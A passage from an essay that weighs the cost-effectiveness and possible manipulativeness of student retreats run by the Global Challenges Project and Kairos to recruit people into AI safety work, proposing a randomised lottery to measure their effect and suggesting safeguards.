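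There is still a decent argument for paying for workshops even though the evidence is thin. Bergal argues that persuading one equally talented friend to work on a problem can nearly double a person's lifetime impact, so even a low success rate might be worth a lot. GCP's last Open Philanthropy grant implies a rough cost of $2,400 to $4,100 a student. If 5–10% of students make a major change of priorities, as Levin's figure suggests, each change costs between $24,000 and $82,000. One commenter on the Czech review cited surveys in which EA organisations valued finding the best candidate for a job at more than $100,000. By that standard, GCP is good value if most of the changes lead to jobs. If only one in ten does, each job costs at least $240,000.

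### What people in the field say influenced them

The broadest evidence comes from Coefficient Giving, which in 2020 and 2023 surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The 2020 survey asked for life stories and views on particular organisations. It focused on people who had probably been influenced fairly recently, according to Eli Rose, who reported the results. In 2023, respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers before seeing any suggestions, and could write anything, including "my partner".

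Of the 329 respondents in the 2023 results, 82 (25%) listed a university group, 66 (20%) listed 80,000 Hours and 38 (12%) listed the EA Global conferences or their regional versions. Seven (2%) listed GCP. Seven also listed ESPR, a summer programme for teenagers, and six listed MATS, which was then in its early years.

So GCP mattered to a few people, but much less often than the student groups it recruits from. I would not conclude more than that without knowing more about who answered. Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations it was asking about, and that people may have had funded programmes in mind because a funder was asking. The answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022, so the seven may have been thinking of GCP's work with organisers rather than a workshop. University groups also run retreats, and someone like Kaufman could easily name the group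 without mentioning the retreat.

A bigger limitation is that the survey sampled people who had entered the field or were close to it. Even with more respondents, it couldn't show what share of GCP's attendees entered the field, or how many would have without GCP.

### A lottery

Choosing students at random from the applicants would show whether retreats bring people into AI safety work. One of the Czech organisers said in 2018 that they would love to see a randomised trial of retreats. Another commenter objected that so many variables affect student groups that the results would be meaningless. This objection is stronger against a trial that compares whole groups than against one that compares individual applicants. If places are assigned at random, the applicants who get one and those who don't will be about equal in ambition, prior interest and everything else, apart from chance differences,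 which shrink as the trial gets larger.

Kairos could admit its best applicants as usual, reject the clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the borderline ones, some of whom it has to reject anyway. A year later, it could look up everyone in the draw, using the method it used to find the 80, and count how many were doing AI safety work. It should compare everyone in the draw who was offered a place with everyone who wasn't, keeping no-shows in the first group, because those who attend may already be more likely to go into AI safety.

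Suppose that 5% of borderline applicants would end up in AI safety work without a workshop, and that a workshop raises this to 15%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number needed in each group is then

n ≈ (1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85))² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 140.

The 0.10 under the first root is the average of the two rates, and the 0.10 at the end is the difference between them. At about 30 people per workshop, 140 admitted students would fill roughly five workshops, or about five months at Kairos's 2026 pace. If only half the places were assigned by lottery, reaching 140 would take nine or ten workshops. Kairos's 2026 job advertisement, *GCP Program Manager*, already lists running programmes "experimentally" and measuring impact among the duties.

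The result would apply to borderline applicants, and the strongest applicants might respond differently. Some applicants who lose the draw will find another programme, but they still belong in the comparison because this is part of what would have happened without the workshop.

The harder problem is that the real effect may be smaller. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 435 people in each group, and admitting that many students would take about fifteen workshops. Levin's 5–10% was a guess about priorities, and the effect on jobs is presumably smaller. If a lottery with 280 applicants found no effect, that would be strong evidence against the idea that workshops triple the number of people who enter the field, but the lottery could easily miss an effect on one student in thirty.

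## Are the retreats manipulative?

Philosophers often define manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. By this definition, someone who gives a student good reasons to worry about pandemics is persuading, even if the student changes careers as a result, but someone who gets the same result by making it embarrassing to disagree is manipulating. Organisers could therefore manipulate students into agreeing with them about pandemics or AI even if their claims are true.

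Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be deliberate. Most organisers seem to believe what they tell students, so if manipulation requires intent, there may be little of it at retreats. But a student could still come home with beliefs that owe more to the people around them than to the arguments, and that would be worth preventing whether or not it counts as manipulation. Not everything that affects students' mood interferes with their reasoning, though, and a quiet house by the sea may well help them think.

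### A convert changes his mind

Dave Banerjee (2023) made the fullest case against retreats in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, after resigning as president of Columbia University's EA group. Three months after getting involved in EA, he had flown to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for longtermist community builders. People at the retreat kept discussing ideas he knew nothing about, and he nodded along. He knew he shouldn't change his mind much after any one conversation, but almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. It took him several months to "sober up", and after rereading some criticisms of EA he decided that he "got duped".

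Banerjee thinks retreats "disable people's epistemic immune system", meaning their usual defences against bad arguments. In an unfamiliar place, contradicting the organisers feels risky, so people keep quiet about their doubts. They hear confident claims about subjects they don't know, and they can't go to their rooms to read the counterarguments because they are there to meet people. They end up trusting whoever is talking. Checking the claims at home only partly helps, because by then people are strongly inclined to believe what they heard.

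People also rewarded agreement. They approved when Banerjee said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and he didn't have to defend the view. When he later said he might not be a longtermist, he had to explain himself.

The retreat that converted Banerjee was not a GCP workshop. Jessica McCurdy, who led the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), apologised to him in the comments and said he had attended a CEA summit, which was probably the same event. He also describes five days of arguments, while GCP's workshops last three days.

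He mentions GCP only as somewhere he sent people. At the end of a fellowship he was leading, he asked the five participants what they considered the most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He pushed the two who said AI safety to apply for GCP workshops, EA conferences and the group's advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three. If other organisers did the same, students at GCP workshops would rarely have met anyone who had heard the arguments and rejected them.

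There is little published criticism of GCP's own workshops. Perhaps most students liked them, or perhaps the unhappy ones didn't write about it. Banerjee's experience is only indirect evidence about GCP, which also runs events of that type.

### Twenty people or one argument?

Hearing many people agree can be very good evidence, but only if they reached their views separately. Suppose a student arrives thinking there is a 10% chance that AI safety is the world's most important problem. In odds, that is 1 to 9. Over the weekend, 20 people say that it is. Suppose each of them is 1.5 times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and for independent pieces of evidence we multiply the odds by each ratio in turn:

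1/9 × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 369, which is a probability of about 99.7%.

Now suppose all 20 are repeating one argument from the same book. The student has really received one piece of evidence:

1/9 × 1.5 ≈ 0.17, which is a probability of about 14%.

If the 20 people had four independent lines of thought between them, the answer would be 36%. A student on the second day of a retreat can't easily tell which of these cases applies, and 20 separate conversations feel like 20 pieces of evidence.

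The student may have learned even less, because the organisers chose the guests. People who work on AI safety will say at a workshop that it matters, whether or not they are right. In that case, each likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the student should stay near 10%. A participant in the Harvard and MIT workshop wrote in *Are we cooked?* that such events "calibrate their focus by surrounding them with other like-minded people". Global Challenges Project also listed meeting "like-minded students" among the benefits of its 2025 workshops.

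These calculations only measure how strongly other people's agreement should count as evidence. A student who follows the argument and finds it convincing can reasonably change their mind much more, even after hearing it once. But Banerjee couldn't judge the arguments at the time.

William MacAskill, among the first to reply to Banerjee, said he had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his beliefs was that they might have been very different in a different social environment. MacAskill has spent his career on these questions, so a newcomer is unlikely to be better at judging the arguments separately from the social pressure.

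Banerjee also ran his own retreat, for students from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and Penn who were all new to EA. He thought the social side went well, but he convinced nobody and felt he had failed. This fits his theory, since there was no crowd of believers for the newcomers to trust. It also fits Levin's advice to keep newcomers to less than half of the group. But one retreat could have failed for many other reasons.

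### The replies

McCurdy rejected the idea that retreats work mainly by disabling people's defences, though she called retreats "high-variance". She argued that people rarely have time in ordinary life to think about big ideas and what to do about them, and that meeting people who have acted on such ideas makes doing so seem possible. This is a good reason to hold retreats, but it doesn't answer Banerjee's complaint, because a student can spend a weekend thinking about what to do if AI is dangerous without examining whether it is.

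McCurdy did agree that attendees need other communities to return to and a safe way out. Her first retreats were intense, and she often felt she didn't belong. She didn't regret going, but she was glad to go back to people who could challenge the ideas. The danger is presumably greatest for students whose friends are all in EA. She also said that when CEA declines to support a group, the most common reason is roughly that the organisers agree with EA ideas without understanding them or the important arguments around them. So CEA was seeing the problem that Banerjee described, and often enough to screen for it.

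Other commenters attacked his evidence. Banerjee had written that something has probably gone wrong if a student with no background in AI finishes a fellowship and decides that AI safety is the most important issue. One commenter asked whether people need a background in climate science before they can prioritise climate change. Banerjee had tried to answer this objection in advance by saying that less mainstream causes need more evidence, but the commenter thought this just meant deferring to wider society. I think the commenter is right, since most people have no background in any of the world's biggest problems and still have to choose between them.

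Another commenter was also right that two converts out of five were weak evidence of groupthink, and that it would be better to ask whether the two could explain their view in their own words. Banerjee's stronger evidence is that nearly every highly engaged person he knew had settled on AI safety. The exceptions had been committed to animal welfare beforehand or had a strong background in biology. But he admits that people probably become highly engaged because they already saw the world in a similar way. If those who disagree leave, the people who remain will agree with each other even if nobody has changed anyone's mind.

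His claim that agreement earns approval has better support. One commenter had met a fairly new member of a university group who said they "should" believe AI safety or longtermism was the top cause, but whose real priority turned out to be mental health. A former organiser at another university was sure they could get money from CEA by lying about prioritising AI safety. But another commenter said senior EAs in the San Francisco Bay Area had often pressed them to explain why they were worried about AI and to answer counterarguments.

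These accounts may all be accurate. One commenter suggested that the people who reward bad reasoning are mostly group leaders and other students. If so, the problem should be worse at retreats that students run for each other than at workshops with experienced researchers, provided the researchers ask hard questions. The comments don't show how common the problem is. One reader said Banerjee's description of retreats matched their own experience "almost disconcertingly", while an organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen nothing like it and thought Banerjee should have written only about Columbia.

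### Teaching people to think

A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, compared the retreats to CFAR's workshops, which deliberately used the same kind of intensity to make people open to changing their minds. The commenter considered this inherently risky but acceptable because, in their experience, the staff only taught people how to think better. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risk was extremely important, yet the commenter never heard them discuss how to apply the techniques to AI safety. After learning that EA retreats used a similar atmosphere to promote a particular cause, the commenter was much less keen on continuing the university programmes as they were.

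I find this distinction helpful, though it isn't clear-cut. Choosing which thinking techniques to teach can also influence what students conclude, and a workshop on AI safety can't avoid the subject of AI safety. But students can test a technique at home more easily than a claim about when AI will automate research. The weekend in Maine had some of both. The emotional peak on the last night affected students without giving them a reason to believe anything, while in the session on criticisms of EA they were asked to think for themselves.

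MacAskill proposed that AI safety become a separate movement from EA, mainly because he worried that AI would otherwise crowd out everything else in EA. A split might also make recruitment more honest. One commenter understood Banerjee to be complaining that groups present EA as an open question and then steer people towards approved answers. A workshop that openly recruits for AI safety doesn't have this problem. However, another commenter worried that separate groups would have even less intellectual diversity. GCP has since joined an AI safety nonprofit, a step towards the separation MacAskill proposed. Its 2025 workshops fell somewhere in between, since the advertisement offered to help students decide where they stood but covered only two fields.

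One commenter defended some pressure because they thought many people need a push to start taking ideas seriously and are grateful for it afterwards. They also thought that some people who join for bad reasons might still do good work, and weren't sure that sound reasoning should always come before impact. This argument must appeal to many people who believe that AI could kill everyone. But anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that students are deciding for themselves. The argument also depends on the organisers being right, and if they are wrong, they will have selected the people least likely to notice.

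### Second thoughts among organisers

Levin withdrew his endorsement of his post about retreats within three weeks of Banerjee's post. In a comment on 24 August 2023, he saw "some merit" in Banerjee's criticism. In a note at the top of his own post, he went further and said Banerjee was right about the part retreats play in the problems of EA groups. He now wanted student groups to focus on learning and on becoming excellent at useful things, mostly through discussion and working together on campus. He credited this approach with part of the success of Harvard's AI safety group.

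His other reasons had nothing to do with manipulation. They were the time retreats took, their lack of a specific audience, and the word "retreat" itself, which he thought was wrong for events with so much taught content. He preferred "workshop". He no longer thought retreats should be a top priority for every group, but he still thought groups should consider running them.

A critic named Theo had already made a related complaint about student groups, though not about retreats. He or she described organisers who read from scripts and kept a database of notes on conversations with students without asking the students. One organiser admitted being tempted by the idea of a series of moves that would turn an undergraduate into an AI safety researcher.

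Banerjee was mostly concerned about the people who join, while Theo was concerned about the people who leave. A student who questions the assumptions at the first session, is thanked but not answered, and never comes back might have been the group's best critic. A student who badly wants a purpose stays and becomes highly engaged. The organisers count highly engaged members, so they see a success and don't notice the loss, and after a few years the students who stayed are running the groups.

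Theo suggested that organisers avoid anything that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. This is a decent practical test for manipulation, since influence that only works while hidden probably doesn't work by giving people reasons. Organisers of a beginners' retreat could explain on the first evening why so many committed people are there and why the career session comes when it does. If these choices would no longer influence students once explained, the organisers should worry about using them.

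James of GCP, presumably James Aung, thanked Theo in a long reply and agreed that they needed to think hard about how to build the movement. *All of james's Comments + Replies* includes this reply and his answers about a prize he was offering for FAQ entries on difficult questions in EA. He wanted the entries to defend "our urgent longtermist view". He expected that an onlooker might accuse his team of advertising one side of an unsettled debate as the correct answer, and said a good entry would acknowledge the disagreement. It isn't clear that the FAQ was for GCP, and it isn't evidence of how the workshops went. But at least one person at GCP openly wanted to persuade people of a particular view.

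### What students risk in 2026

Banerjee gave up little in his conversion that he couldn't get back. He changed his priorities, ran a student club for a year and then changed his mind. Kairos reports that some people in the field now go further and drop out of university. Banerjee took several months to start doubting, so a student with the same experience today might drop out before having any doubts.

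Kairos doesn't say that workshops cause people to drop out. Students also depend less on the people in the room than Banerjee did. Many now apply because of AI news, so they have heard about the risks elsewhere and can compare what a speaker tells them with what has already happened.

But the hosts have more power than they used to. Kairos says its programmes are only as good as its ability to tell others who the most promising participants are, and it has set up a team to identify, screen and refer people across the field. The team's first big project is Talent Commons, the shared database of participants and job applicants. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists a job for an engineer to build it, including access controls for "sensitive career data". According to the listing, the database would connect MATS, 80,000 Hours and Horizon, which places people in policy jobs.

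The database could be good for students. It might save them from filling in the same application repeatedly, and they can see what it contains about them, whereas most job applicants can't see what recruiters say about them in private. But it also gives students a reason to hide their doubts. One supporter of Kairos, who runs a university group, says that it screens strongly for people who "actually care about making AI go well". A student who knows this may not want to spend a workshop arguing that the risk is exaggerated, even if Kairos would admire the argument. Students can opt out of the database, but that doesn't help much if employers come to treat it as the normal place to look.

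Kairos could deal with part of this by keeping what students say in discussions out of the database and telling them so before they arrive. It could also separate the people who lead discussions from those who make referrals, though this would be harder at a small event where everyone eats together.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is reading beforehand, which gives students time to check claims before they are surrounded by people who believe them. Global Challenges Project (GCP) assigned reading for the 2025 workshops, and this is the only safeguard discussed here that it is known to use. It would work better if the reading included good critics. One of Banerjee's commenters had found no substantive criticism in an EA group's AI safety reading list. Another suggested pairing articles with opposing ones, but warned that this would be a lot of work.

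Organisers could also invite people who know the subject well and disagree. This would make the testimony less one-sided and show students that they can disagree without losing anyone's respect. Such people exist even within the movement. In 2023, MacAskill described most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre close to EA, as pretty sceptical of existential risk from AI. The critics have to be capable, because a weak opponent makes the organisers' case look stronger than it is. GCP welcomes undecided students, but they can't take the place of informed critics.

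Free time helps students who otherwise can't stop to check anything, but only if they can spend it alone without missing something important. The unsigned *Workshop Schedule* leaves the first evening open for "games and socialising", which is pleasant but keeps everyone together.

Students should not make commitments at the retreat, when they are tired, excited and surrounded by people who would be pleased if they did. Organisers could keep the career session but ask everyone to wait a month before acting on it, especially anyone thinking of leaving a degree. Some students would then return to their old plans through the inertia that Levin wanted retreats to overcome. I think the wait is worthwhile even so, because a good reason to change careers should still be convincing a month later.

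Finally, someone should talk to the students a few months afterwards, ideally someone with no jobs to offer. Banerjee wished that experienced EAs would ask newcomers more often why they take AI safety seriously, and one of his commenters suggested asking people for the strongest counterargument to what they have just said. Students who can answer both questions have probably thought it through, whatever happened at the workshop. Kairos surveys participants before and after its programmes, but it hasn't said whether it contacts GCP's students again after the excitement has worn off.
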